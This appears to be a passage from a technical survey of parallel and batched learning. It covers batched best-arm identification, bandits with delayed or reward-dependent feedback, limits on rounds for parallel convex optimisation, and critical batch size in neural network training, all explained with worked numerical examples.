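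The proof uses a problem with several levels of arms. Each level has gaps B times smaller than the level before it and about B² times fewer arms, so every level takes about the same total number of experiments to rule out. If a team's total number of experiments is close to a lone player's, it can give each arm only a few trials in the first round. Those trials rule out the first level, and the second round can do the same for the second level. Adapting within a round hardly helps because this problem has more players than arms, and each player runs so few experiments that its own results look almost like coin tosses.

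When the team instead has a set error probability and no time limit, a near-full speed-up takes at least order ln(1/Δ) / (ln ln k + ln ln(1/Δ)) rounds, given enough players. Suppose 100 players compare two arms without knowing the gap. If the gap is 0.1, a lone player needs about 100 experiments, so the team has to meet after about one experiment each to be 100 times faster. If the gap is 0.01, those 100 results are too few to identify the better arm, and the team has to meet again after about 100 experiments each. An even smaller gap would require another meeting. The players cannot skip the early meetings, because the gap might be large.

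### Knowing the gap

A learner that knows a lower bound Δ on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up can find the best arm in very few rounds, because it can work out how many trials a comparison takes. *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for ordinary batches that does this in log* K rounds. The method uses order K/Δ² experiments, the fewest possible in the worst case.

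The iterated logarithm, log* K, is how many times one must take the logarithm, starting from K, to reach 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, 65,536 goes to 16, then 4, then 2, then 1, so its log* is 4. The value stays at 5 or below until K has nearly 20,000 digits.

The number of rounds grows this slowly because each round makes the next one far more accurate. If every arm gets x/Δ² trials, the share of inferior arms that look good by luck falls exponentially with x. The learner keeps only a similarly small share of the arms, so the same budget gives each remaining arm exponentially more trials. So x rises to something like eˣ in the next round, and to e raised to that power in the round after. Earlier methods dropped a constant share of the arms in every round. Dropping half each time takes 16 rounds to get from 65,536 arms to one.

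Agarwal and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, so the learner needs log* K rounds to achieve the optimal total number of experiments. In practice, two rounds may be enough. For 65,536 arms and a 5% chance of error, the formulas in their algorithm give 32/Δ² experiments per arm with one round, about 18/Δ² with two and 20/Δ² with three. The total rises with three rounds because, by the third, the experiments that keep the error below 5% outnumber those that depend on the number of arms.

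Using a known gap in this way can waste experiments, because the method treats every arm as if it were as close to the best as the runner-up. In the earlier example of 100 arms, where one rival is within 0.01 of the best and the other 98 are far worse, K/Δ² is 1,000,000, while H is about 10,100. The optimal worst-case total is therefore about 100 times what an adaptive learner needs on that problem. Underestimating the gap also increases the number of experiments, which quadruples if the lower bound is half the true gap.

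A learner with no bound on the gap has to search for the gap's scale. Hillel and colleagues' elimination method takes up to eight exchanges to do this when the gap is 0.01 and up to 11 when it is 0.001. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the number of rounds has to depend on the gaps when the total number of experiments must adapt to them. Two years later, Tao and colleagues proved a lower bound indicating that it does, at least when the team is large.

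### Batched methods for very small error probabilities

Later research on batched best-arm identification tries to reduce the number of batches while also bringing the number of experiments down to the exact theoretical minimum. When the permitted error probability δ is small, that minimum is approximately T*·log(1/δ), where the constant T* depends on the arms' averages. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) looks for methods that come close to this minimum in few batches. It assumes that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution, and covers questions besides which arm is best.

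*Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (2023) shows that, when there is a single best arm, a constant number of batches can achieve the minimum total in expectation as δ goes to zero. The required total then grows without limit, so the learner can run a pilot batch that is large enough to estimate every average accurately but still a negligible share of the total. It uses these estimates to divide the second batch among the arms in nearly the best proportions. If the evidence then falls short of the standard for δ, the learner runs more batches, but this becomes rarer as δ shrinks.

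This does not contradict Tao and colleagues' lower bound, which has to hold for every gap even when the permitted error is as high as one in three. In the constant-batch argument, the gap stays fixed while δ shrinks, so the pilot eventually becomes long enough to detect any gap. At a typical δ of 0.05, log(1/δ) is only about 3, and no pilot can be informative while using a negligible share of the samples. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* itself warns that results for δ approaching zero may offer little practical guidance.

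Equipment can limit both the number of experiments in a batch and the number of trials of any one arm within it. *Best Arm Identification in Batched Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2023) considers this case with many arms and few batches. If a laboratory runs five batches with at most four replicates of each compound per batch, no compound gets more than 20 trials. The difference between two compounds' averages then has a standard error of about 0.32 standard deviations, so the laboratory will often miss a smaller gap, however many compounds fit in a batch.

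### Laboratories that publish once

Suppose 100 laboratories are looking for the best of many candidate materials, which one laboratory would need 100 years to find alone. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the model predicts that the 100 laboratories would take about ten years if each published once at the end, about three years with three exchanges along the way, and about one year if they shared everything continuously. Publishing once would also use ten times as many experiments in total as continuous sharing. A few well-timed exchanges give most of the benefit of continuous sharing.

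These predictions depend on a division of labour that independent laboratories seldom have. In the one-exchange method, each player searches a random share of the arms, large enough to overlap with other players' shares. Laboratories that all pursued the same few favourites would leave the other candidates untested, and laboratories that each avoided their competitors' candidates would have too little pooled evidence on any one candidate.

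Unlike many scientists, each player retests its pick and publishes only the average from that retest. It leaves out the trials that led it to choose the arm, because those tend to overstate the arm's quality. In methods with several exchanges, players must share their averages for all surviving arms, including those that did badly, whereas a laboratory that publishes only its successes leaves others to repeat its failures.

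Another assumption is that an arm has the same average reward for every player. Laboratories differ in equipment and technique. Suppose these differences shift a laboratory's results by 0.05 on average. If ten laboratories test one material and ten others test a second, these differences alone give the comparison an error of about 0.02. This error is twice the gap of 0.01 in the earlier example, and further trials in the same laboratories would not reduce it.

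Finally, the model fixes the list of arms in advance, whereas laboratories often get ideas for new materials from each other's results. A laboratory that has to wait ten years for those results cannot start work on the ideas until then, so publishing only once probably slows the search more than the √k result suggests.

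## What does it cost when results arrive late?

A laboratory that starts a new experiment whenever a bench comes free always does so without the results of the experiments still running. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, the missing results reduce the total reward by at most about one unit per concurrent experiment, however long the laboratory continues. If the rewards can change over time, the loss keeps growing for as long as the laboratory continues.

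### Copies and queues

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how to make any bandit method designed for immediate results work with late ones. The learner starts with one copy of the method, which chooses an experiment and then waits for the result. When the next experiment is due, the learner uses any copy that isn't waiting, or creates a new one if they all are. Each copy gets its own result before it chooses again, so the method's usual guarantee applies to every copy.

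If every result arrives 1,000 experiments late, this method runs 1,001 copies of the learner, and over a million experiments each copy makes about 1,000 choices. With ten arms, a copy's worst-case regret is of order √(10 × 1,000) = 100, so the total is about 100,000. A learner with immediate results would have a regret of about 3,200. In general, the method multiplies worst-case regret by √(d + 1), where d is the delay. It is wasteful because each copy has to find the best arm without using the other copies' results.

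When rewards come from fixed distributions, one result from an arm is as informative as any other from that arm, so Joulani and colleagues' second method runs a single copy of the algorithm and keeps a queue of unused results for each arm. When the algorithm selects an arm, the learner gives it a result from that arm's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner runs experiments on that arm until a result arrives.

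The penalty for delay is now added to the regret instead of multiplying it. Consider the last time the learner tries some inferior arm i. The arm's queue must be empty, so the copy has already used every result that has come back and is asking for one more. The number of real trials can therefore exceed the number the copy asked for only by the number of that arm's trials in flight. Each extra trial costs Δᵢ, which gives

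regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Δ₁G₁ + Δ₂G₂ + … + Δ_K G_K

where Gᵢ is the largest number of trials of arm i that are ever in flight at once. With a constant delay, Gᵢ is at most d, so the penalty stops growing once the learner has run more than a few times d experiments per arm. An upper-confidence-bound rule doesn't even need queues. Joulani and colleagues proved that it has the same penalty if it simply calculates its scores from the results it has.

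With many arms, the queue method can still waste a lot of trials. Suppose the copy selects each of ten arms once. With a delay of 1,000, the learner runs the first arm about 1,000 times before any result arrives, then does the same with each of the others. If nine of the arms have a gap of 1, the learner loses about 9,000. A learner that took turns among the ten arms while waiting would lose only about 900 before the first results arrived.

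*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) proves that sharing the waiting time in this way works in general. Up to a factor of log K, the penalty for delay is the largest number of experiments in flight multiplied by the average gap. No method can do much better when the delay is a constant d, because the learner must make its first d choices without any results. If nothing distinguishes the arms beforehand, each of those choices has an expected loss equal to the average gap.

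### Rewards that change over time

Some problems have no fixed reward distributions because prices move, readers lose interest in a headline, or competitors respond. Theorists cover these cases by supposing that an adversary sets every arm's reward for every trial, in whatever way hurts the learner most. Regret is then measured against the single arm that would have done best overall. The queue method fails because an old result may not describe the arm's present reward, but the method with separate copies still works.

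Joulani and colleagues concluded that delay multiplies regret against an adversary. Their matching lower bound covered only an easier setting, in which the learner sees every arm's reward after each trial, and their conclusion turned out to be too pessimistic for bandits. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best achievable regret with a constant delay d is of order √((K + d)T), up to logarithmic factors, whereas separate copies give √(K(d + 1)T). When delays vary, the later bound is √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays.

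An adversary that holds the rewards constant for 1,000 trials at a time shows why K and d are added. With a delay of 1,000, no result from a block arrives in time to help within that block. But a bandit learner can try all ten arms during the block and eventually learn the reward of each. It is then nearly as well informed as a learner that sees every arm's reward, so seeing only the reward of the arm it tried adds little to its regret. The problem is now one of choosing well across 1,000 blocks, where a mistake can add up to 1,000 to the regret in each block. Regret in such a problem is of order 1,000 × √1,000, or about 32,000, which is also the value of √D.

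The table compares the results for a million experiments, ten arms and a constant delay of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Rewards | Method | Regret without delay | Added by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distributions | Queues | 3,200 | up to 9,000 |
| Fixed distributions | Shared waiting | 3,200 | up to 1,000 |
| Adversary | Separate copies | 3,200 | 97,000 |
| Adversary | Best achievable | 3,200 | 32,000 |

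If all the inferior arms have the same gap, the total regret for fixed distributions with shared waiting is lower than the total in the table. Regret without delay reaches 3,200 only when the gaps are about 0.003, and delay then adds only about 3. As the number of experiments grows, delay also adds increasingly more regret against an adversary than it does for fixed distributions. With ten million experiments, it would still add at most 1,000 for fixed distributions, but the amount it adds against an adversary would rise to 100,000.

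A few extremely late results need not matter much, even against an adversary, because the learner can ignore them, and each ignored result adds at most 1 to the penalty. Suppose most results have a delay of 10, but 100 have a delay of 500,000. √D is then about 7,700, and ignoring the 100 late results reduces the penalty to about 3,300.

A learner often doesn't know which kind of problem it faces. Schlisselberg and colleagues give an algorithm that nearly achieves the best possible regret in both. It starts by eliminating arms as if their distributions were fixed, but occasionally retries eliminated arms in case they have improved. If the results become too unlikely under fixed distributions, or the losses grow too large, it switches to a method designed for an adversary. With a few arms, fixed distributions, a million experiments and a delay of 1,000, its regret bound is of order 2,000. The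 best earlier algorithm that handled both kinds of problem had a bound that could be as high as 32,000.

### How many workers are useful?

Suppose P workers run experiments without pause, and each experiment takes the same time. When one worker finishes, the other P − 1 are still busy, so the learner chooses the next experiment with P − 1 results missing. P workers therefore create a delay of P − 1. If experiments vary in length, a slow one can have a longer delay, but the learner never has more than P − 1 results missing when it makes a choice. The penalties above depend on the number of missing results, so they still apply.

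With fixed distributions, the penalty is at most about P, the number of workers, and the worst-case regret without delay is about √(KT), so the number of workers can grow to about √(KT) before the penalty matches that regret. For ten arms and a million experiments, that is about 3,200 workers. If each experiment takes a day, they finish in 316 days, whereas a single worker would take more than 2,700 years.

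This is a worst-case limit, and it changes when the gaps are known. If all nine inferior arms have a gap of 0.1, a sequential learner's regret is of order 1,200, and the penalty matches it at about 14,000 workers. If the gaps are all 1, a sequential learner's regret is only about 120, and 140 workers are enough to double it. Against an adversary, the penalty is about √(PT), which equals √(KT) when P is about K. The useful number of workers is then about ten, the number of arms.

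The limit of 3,200 workers is consistent with the earlier finding that five rounds are nearly enough for a million experiments, even though the largest of those rounds contains 377,000 experiments. The five-round plan starts with a small round and runs the large ones only after early results have ruled out the clearly worse arms. A laboratory with a constant number of workers has to keep them all busy from the first day, when it has no results and can tolerate only about √(KT) uninformed choices.

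Equal batches have much the same limit as constant workers. A batch is a pattern of delays in which the first experiment's result is delayed longest and the last one's least. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) proves that, when no result from a batch can arrive before the batch ends, a batched learner can make exactly the same choices as any delay-tolerant method, with the same regret. So 316 equal batches of about 3,200 experiments each also keep the penalty near the sequential regret.

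### Random delays and missing results

Delays are rarely constant, but random variation alone adds little to the number of results missing at once. Joulani and colleagues showed that if delays are independent and random, with an average of 1,000 experiments, the largest number of results missing at once over a million experiments is at most about 1,260 on average. This holds even if a single delay can be arbitrarily long.

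An average is no help when some results never arrive, because the average delay is then infinite. What matters instead is how long it takes for a reasonable share of the results to come in. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, prove a bound of this kind for linear bandits, where n features describe each option and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. Up to constants, their bound is

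√(nT log(KT) / q) + Q(q)

where Q(q) is the delay within which at least a share q of every option's results arrives. The bound holds for every q, so the most favourable value applies. Suppose 80% of results arrive within 500 experiments and the rest never do. Setting q to 0.8 raises the first term by 12% and adds 500.

In a linear bandit, each result also gives information about other options, so the learner can test a few informative options instead of all of them. But when results are delayed, an option that gets very few trials can hold up the whole analysis while the learner waits for its results. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that the learner can give every tested option a reasonable share of the trials and lose only a constant factor in accuracy. This makes the delay penalty independent of the number of features. The previous best bound multiplied the average delay by n^(3/2), where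 n is the number of features, which is a factor of 1,000 for 100 features.

In other problems, called Lipschitz bandits, the options form a continuum, such as all temperatures in a range, and similar options give similar rewards. The learner divides the range into cells, discards the poor ones and divides the rest more finely. In *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays*, Liu, Chen and Huang (2026) prove that arbitrary delays with total D add at most about √D to the regret bound without delay, whether rewards come from fixed distributions or from an adversary. In a typical one-dimensional problem with T experiments, the bound without delay is of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million experiments, and a constant delay of 1,000 would add about 32,000. Earlier work on the same algorithm gives a smaller increase for random delays, based on the time by which a given share of results has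 arrived.

Delay can do far more damage when the learner relies on a prediction model that changes sharply with each new result. In *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025) study learners that use such a model to choose an action for each user or patient. They construct a case in which the model predicts perfectly when every result arrives immediately, but every algorithm that relies on it has regret proportional to T when each result arrives one experiment late. Their algorithm avoids this by requiring the model's predictions to change little in total over the run.

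### Delays that depend on the reward

The results so far, apart from some of the adversarial ones, assume that good and bad outcomes take equally long to arrive, but often they don't. Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%. A's failures show up within a week, but doctors need a year to confirm its successes, while all of B's outcomes are known within a week. After a month, A's observed success rate is zero, so a learner that averages the results it has would drop the better treatment.

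Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, avoids this by counting every missing result as a success, a method Lancewicki and colleagues introduced in 2021. If 100 patients have received A and 40 failures have come back, A's estimated success rate is 60%. The estimate for an inferior arm is too high while its results are missing, so the learner keeps trying that arm and the delay adds to the penalty. But missing results can never make the best arm look worse than it is, so the learner can find the best arm even if none of that arm's results ever arrive. In Han's bound, the penalty for delay depends only on how long the inferior arms' results take to arrive.

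That bound describes how regret grows, but its constants are too large for it to predict the actual amount. With ten arms and a million experiments, the bound exceeds a million, which is the maximum possible regret.

The bound also requires that, for each inferior arm, failures that never arrive make up a smaller share of the trials than the arm's gap. Successes that never arrive do no harm, because the method counts them correctly. Suppose two treatments have identical records, with 10% of patients lost to follow-up in each group. If all the lost patients recovered under one treatment and none did under the other, the recovery rates differ by 0.1, but nobody can tell from the data which treatment is better. With 1,000 patients, any method would lose at least 50 successes in one of the two possible cases. That is as bad as the even split in the first example, and more patients wouldn't help.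 Even when the missing failures are only half the gap, the part of the regret bound that doesn't depend on delay is four times as large. Han proves that a factor of this size is unavoidable in general.

In linear bandits, the penalty can be about √n times larger when the delay depends on the reward. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove this with a problem in which only about 1/√n of each option's results help to identify the best option. If those results are the late ones, their delay can be about √n times the average, and the learner finds out almost nothing about which option is best until they arrive.

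Occasionally the delay itself is informative. In network routing, a slow route is a bad route, and it also takes longer to measure. When arms are separate, a growing number of missing results is therefore a reason to abandon an arm, and the penalty depends only on the best arm's average delay. This doesn't work in linear bandits, because the learner may be assessing one option through trials of others, and slow results from those trials don't show that the option itself is slow.

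### Early signals

A learner can sometimes avoid waiting by using an earlier measurement that predicts the final result. An advertiser sees clicks long before purchases, and a doctor may see a change in a blood test years before knowing whether a drug prevents heart disease.

Esposito and colleagues worked out when such signals help. In their model, each trial immediately produces one of S possible signals, and the final reward depends only on the signal. If the average reward for each signal stays the same, the best achievable regret is of order

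√((K + min(S, d)) T)

up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms, five signals, a million experiments and a delay of 1,000, this is about 3,900, compared with 32,000 without signals. Esposito and colleagues' method waits for the final results until it has at least d of them for a given signal. From then on, whenever that signal appears, it uses a slightly optimistic estimate of the signal's average reward straight away. If there are more possible signals than the delay is long, this provides no advantage, because learning what each signal means takes too long.

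If the link between signals and rewards can shift arbitrarily, the regret returns to √((K + d)T), the same as without signals, because the learner would have to wait for the final results to find out what today's signals mean. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) gives an example of a stable link, in which the popularity of books changes but the chance that someone reads a book after downloading it does not. A learner can still go wrong with a stable link if the link differs between arms. For example, a misleading cover might attract many downloads from people who soon stop reading, and a learner that treated all downloads as equal would recommend that book too often.

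Spotify uses early signals to recommend new podcasts. It aims to have listeners return to a show over the 60 days after they discover it, but by the time it has 60 days of data, the show is no longer new. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns from older shows how listening on each day relates to the 60-day total. For a new show, the model uses the days observed so far to estimate the total and the uncertainty of that estimate. Thompson sampling then uses both to decide what to recommend. In tests on listening data, the predictions were fairly accurate after ten days.

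Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the average loss per recommendation. It equals the bound for a learner that waits the full 60 days, multiplied by exp(−V), where V is the information that the early data provide about a show's long-term average. Each additional bit of information halves the bound. The learner would do as well as it would with no delay if the first day predicted the total perfectly. If early data predicted nothing, having more listeners would not help during the first 60 days, because none of their 60-day totals would be known yet.

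An earlier paper on the same system, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), compared this approach with two simpler ones on data from 200 shows. Waiting for the full result did badly because the learner had no feedback to guide its choices until the first results arrived. Treating engagement on the second day as the goal worked about as well as the full model for the first month, but then fell behind. That method settles on the shows that do best on day two, and more data only reinforce the choice. The full model gives the early signal less weight as data from later days arrive. Zhang and colleagues report that a large randomised test on Spotify's users also favoured the approach, which the company now uses in its main recommendation system.

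## Which problems need many rounds however many experiments run at once?

Suppose someone has to find one number in a sorted list of 1,000,000. Checking one entry per round, they start in the middle, see which half contains the number, and repeat the process with that half. This takes 20 rounds. Nine checks per round divide the remaining list into ten parts instead of two, so the search takes six rounds, and with 999 checks per round it takes two. With a width of P checks per round, the number of rounds is about

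log(length of the list) / log(P + 1).

The speed-up grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks per round. Going from one check per round to 999 makes the search ten times faster but raises the total number of checks from 20 to 1,998.

Wider rounds help because they cover every possible answer. The first check is always the middle entry. The second is one of two entries, depending on the first answer, and the third is one of four. To do ten steps in one round, the searcher has to check all 1,023 entries those steps might need, while a sequential searcher checks only ten. Each further step doubles the number.

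The number of rounds a problem needs therefore depends on whether the learner can choose useful experiments before seeing the results of earlier ones. In an ordinary bandit problem it can, because the list of arms is fixed and every arm still in contention needs more trials. In the sorted list it can do so only by covering all the possibilities, which soon takes a large number of experiments per round. Some problems have so many possibilities that no realistic number of parallel experiments can cover them.

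### Bandit problems that need few rounds

In a linear bandit, an option's average reward is a weighted sum of its n features. A learner with 10,000 options and 20 features can therefore estimate all the weights by repeatedly testing 20 suitably different options. Which tests are most informative depends only on the features, so the learner can plan a whole batch without any results. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) proves that order log log T batches are enough to match the worst-case regret of sequential learning, which is of order √(nT). Order log T batches are enough for the fixed-gap benchmark.

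They also show that three batches achieve the lowest possible long-run regret as T goes to infinity. The first batch gives rough estimates of the weights, and the second uses them to divide its tests in nearly the best proportions. The third usually assigns all the remaining tests to the option that has done best so far. No method with the same long-run regret can use fewer than three batches on average. As with the constant-batch methods for best-arm identification, three batches may not be enough for a trial of ordinary size.

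Kernel bandits replace the weighted sum with a smooth function of settings such as temperature and pressure. In the standard model, the learner's uncertainty about an untried setting depends on which settings it has tried, not on the results. It can therefore fill a batch by repeatedly adding the setting it is most uncertain about, then discard poor settings once the results arrive. This takes about log log T batches, and Ma and colleagues worked out the constant factor.

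Rougher functions need fewer batches, because even a sequential learner has high regret on them and a larger first batch adds relatively little. In one common model of a fairly rough function of two settings, sequential regret over a million experiments is of order 16,000. A batched learner can therefore start with a batch of 10,000 and finish in four batches, whereas an earlier schedule that starts with 1,000 takes five.

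In a contextual bandit, the best option varies from person to person, and the learner sees some of each person's features before choosing. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2020) show in *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* that with T people and n random features, order log log(T/n²) batches are necessary and sufficient to match sequential regret, up to logarithms. The learner doesn't have to explore deliberately. It always picks the option that looks best, and the random variation in people's features lets it estimate their weights. With ten features and a million people, and ignoring constants and logarithms, two batches give 4.6 times the sequential regret, three give 1.9 times and four give 1.4 times.

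All these methods assume a known form for the rewards. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) drops this assumption and considers two treatments whose success rates vary smoothly with a patient's characteristics. The problem is harder when the treatments are nearly tied for many patients. A sequential algorithm can do as well without information about how common these near-ties are as with it, but an algorithm with a fixed number of batches can't, because the best size for its first batch depends on how common they are.

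With one characteristic and success rates that change at a limited speed, the formula gives a penalty of T^0.24 for two batches, which multiplies the regret by 28 for a million patients. With three batches, the penalty is about T^0.10, or a factor of 4. These figures also ignore constants and logarithms. With on the order of log log T batches, the penalty is at most logarithmic, so this problem needs few rounds even when its difficulty is unknown.

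### Adversaries force frequent updates

The learner needs many more batches if an adversary chooses the features. Suppose the learner splits a million patients into batches, the largest of which has 10,000 patients. The adversary can fill that batch with a new type of patient about whom the other patients reveal nothing. The learner must treat all 10,000 without any relevant results, and gives about half of them the worse treatment. A sequential learner would soon have found the better one.

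With M batches, at least one has T/M or more patients, so the regret is at least of order T/M. Reducing this to order √T requires order √T batches, or about 1,000 for a million patients. Han and colleagues prove this lower bound and show that about √(nT) batches are enough, which is about 3,200 with ten features. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) points out that the bound applies even if the adversary fixes the sequence of patients before learning starts.

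Many batches are also needed when an adversary chooses the rewards. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that regret with M batches is again at least of order T/M. With ten arms (K) and a million trials (T), matching the sequential benchmark of √(KT) therefore takes at least √(T/K), or about 316 batches. If the learner has to fix the batch sizes in advance, the best achievable regret is of order √(T(K + T/M)), up to logarithmic factors. Matching the benchmark then takes about T/K batches, or 100,000 batches of ten trials each. This agrees with the earlier calculation that only about ten workers are useful against an adversary when there are ten arms.

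Running more experiments at once doesn't help in these cases because the useful experiments can't be run early. Nobody can test a treatment on a type of patient who has not yet appeared, or measure next month's rewards today.

### Hidden directions in convex optimisation

Some problems need many rounds even when nothing changes over time and every answer is exact. The best-studied example is minimising a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl and has no false valleys, though it may have sharp creases. The learner picks a point, described by n numbers, and sees the function's height and slope there. Because the answers are exact, the learner gains nothing by repeating a query, and any need for more rounds comes from not knowing which points to query.

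Suppose the point must lie in a ball of radius 1, and the slope is never steeper than 1. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a short way downhill, takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the minimum. *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) notes that cutting-plane methods, which use each slope to rule out part of the remaining region, need about n log(1/ε) queries. The smaller of these two numbers is the best possible for methods that make one query at a time.

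Nemirovski asked in 1994 whether making many queries at once would reduce the number of rounds. He built a function that reveals its shape only one piece at a time, and Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, explain how the argument works in a ball. The function hides N random directions, v₁ to v_N, all at right angles to one another:

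f(x) = the largest of v₁·x − γ, v₂·x − 2γ, …, v_N·x − Nγ

Here v·x is how far the point x lies along direction v, and γ is a small offset. A point that lies equally far against all N directions has height at most −1/√N, so finding a low point requires knowing most of the directions. Each query reveals only the direction that gives the largest value. Because the offsets grow along the list, that direction is either one the learner already knows or the next one on the list, unless the query lies unusually far along a later direction.

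In high dimensions, such luck is extremely rare. With a million variables, a point at distance 1 from the centre typically lies only about 0.001 along a random direction. The largest distance along that direction is about 0.0064 among a billion queries made in one round, and about 0.0091 among a billion billion. A slightly larger offset keeps all the later directions hidden, so each round reveals at most one new direction. After N − 1 rounds, the learner still cannot get far below zero, while the minimum is at most −1/√N. The learner therefore needs about N rounds to reach an accuracy of order 1/√N, as does gradient descent with one query per round.

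The sorted list leaves two possibilities for the second check, but here the next direction could point almost anywhere. A learner who guesses would need around e^5000 queries to reach even 0.1 along it. Polynomially many queries, meaning a number that grows as a fixed power of n, are far too few.

This argument works only for N up to about n^(1/3), because the offsets add up to about Nγ, which has to stay below 1/√N. With a million variables, that is 100 rounds, ignoring logarithms. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, obtained the same limit for the ball and acknowledged that their work was close to Nemirovski's.

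Bubeck and colleagues raised the limit to about √n, or 1,000 rounds, by adding a second function, which they call a wall, that covers the first except near the centre of the ball. A query that lands on the wall reveals almost nothing about the unknown directions. Points near the centre lie less far along each direction, so much smaller offsets are enough to keep the later directions hidden.

Gradient descent takes 1/ε² rounds to reach accuracy ε, so parallel queries bring no substantial benefit when 1/ε² is below about √n. This means the number of variables, n, must be at least about 1/ε⁴. *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods* (2021) gives this threshold with an extra logarithmic factor. With that factor, and ignoring constants, the threshold is about 23,000 variables for an accuracy of 0.1 and 460 million for 0.01.

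With fewer variables, parallel queries do help, but a great many are needed. Bubeck and colleagues' method replaces the function with its average over random nearby points, which smooths out the creases. It uses the parallel queries to model this smoother function around the current point, and can then make faster progress than gradient descent. The table compares the two methods for a million variables, ignoring constants and logarithms.

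| Accuracy ε | Rounds, gradient descent | Rounds, parallel method | Total queries, parallel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 464 | 46 billion |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,154 | 22 trillion |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 trillion |

Gradient descent makes one query per round. At an accuracy of 0.01, Bubeck and colleagues' parallel method is about five times faster but makes two billion times as many queries. They conjecture that no method can use fewer rounds in the range where theirs beats gradient descent.

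With only a few variables, the number of rounds is small again. *Minimax Bounds on Stochastic Batched Convex Optimization* (2018) shows that, with noisy queries, order n log log q rounds nearly match sequential learning, where n is the number of variables and q is the number of queries per round. For three variables and a million queries per round, that is about 13 rounds, ignoring constants. The log log factor also appears in bandit problems.

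The shape of the region also matters. Nie, Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in ℓₚ Geometries*, prove lower bounds for a family of regions between a ball and a box. Parallel queries are no help for about √n rounds when the region is a ball, and this number falls towards n^(1/3) as the region approaches a box. Nemirovski's original result was for the box. According to *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018), he conjectured that the box requires on the order of n log(1/ε)/log P rounds, with P queries per round. For large n, this is far above the bound he proved. It is the sorted-list formula multiplied by n, as if the learner had to search n lists one after another.

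Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, finds the same contrast for functions that may have several valleys, where the aim is only to find a nearly flat point. With the function's other parameters set to 1, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 million rounds in sufficiently high dimensions, even with polynomially many queries per round. On a line, there are only two directions to go, so the learner can search it like a sorted list. This takes about 13 rounds with one query per round and about two rounds with 99.

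These lower bounds rely on functions that mathematicians designed to be difficult. They prove that no method can guarantee a large reduction in rounds for every function, but functions that arise in practice may be much easier.

### The critical batch size in neural network training

Training a neural network means searching for good values of millions or billions of weights, and researchers have measured how much parallel work speeds it up. In each training step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how changing the weights would reduce the error. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights once. The computer can calculate all the gradients in a batch at the same time because they use the same weights, but it can't start on the next batch until it has adjusted the weights, because the next gradients depend on the new values.

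A larger batch gives a more accurate average, but an exact gradient still shows only the local slope. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with the formula

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S is the number of steps and E the number of examples needed to reach a given performance. S_min is the number of steps with an extremely large batch, and E_min is the number of examples with a very small one. They called E_min/S_min the critical batch size. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

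Suppose S_min is 10,000 steps and E_min is 10 million examples, so the critical batch size is 1,000.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

The first tenfold increase in batch size makes training 5.5 times faster, if the hardware can process each batch in the same time. The second makes it 1.8 times faster, and the third reduces the number of steps by only 8% while using nine times as many examples.

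McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples in image recognition to millions for agents learning to play the video game Dota 2. They predicted this size to within an order of magnitude from the gradient noise scale, which compares how much gradients vary between examples with the size of the average gradient. They also predicted that the largest useful batch would grow during training, because the average gradient shrinks as the model improves while the gradients still vary between examples.

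Later measurements confirm that the critical batch size grows during training, but not that the gradient noise scale predicts it accurately. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it directly in two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, by resuming training from a saved checkpoint with different batch sizes and finding the largest that still reached the same loss (prediction error) after the same amount of text. In both models, the critical size started near zero, rose rapidly and levelled off at around 4,096. The gradient noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as an intuition for why large batches stop helping, not as an exact estimate.

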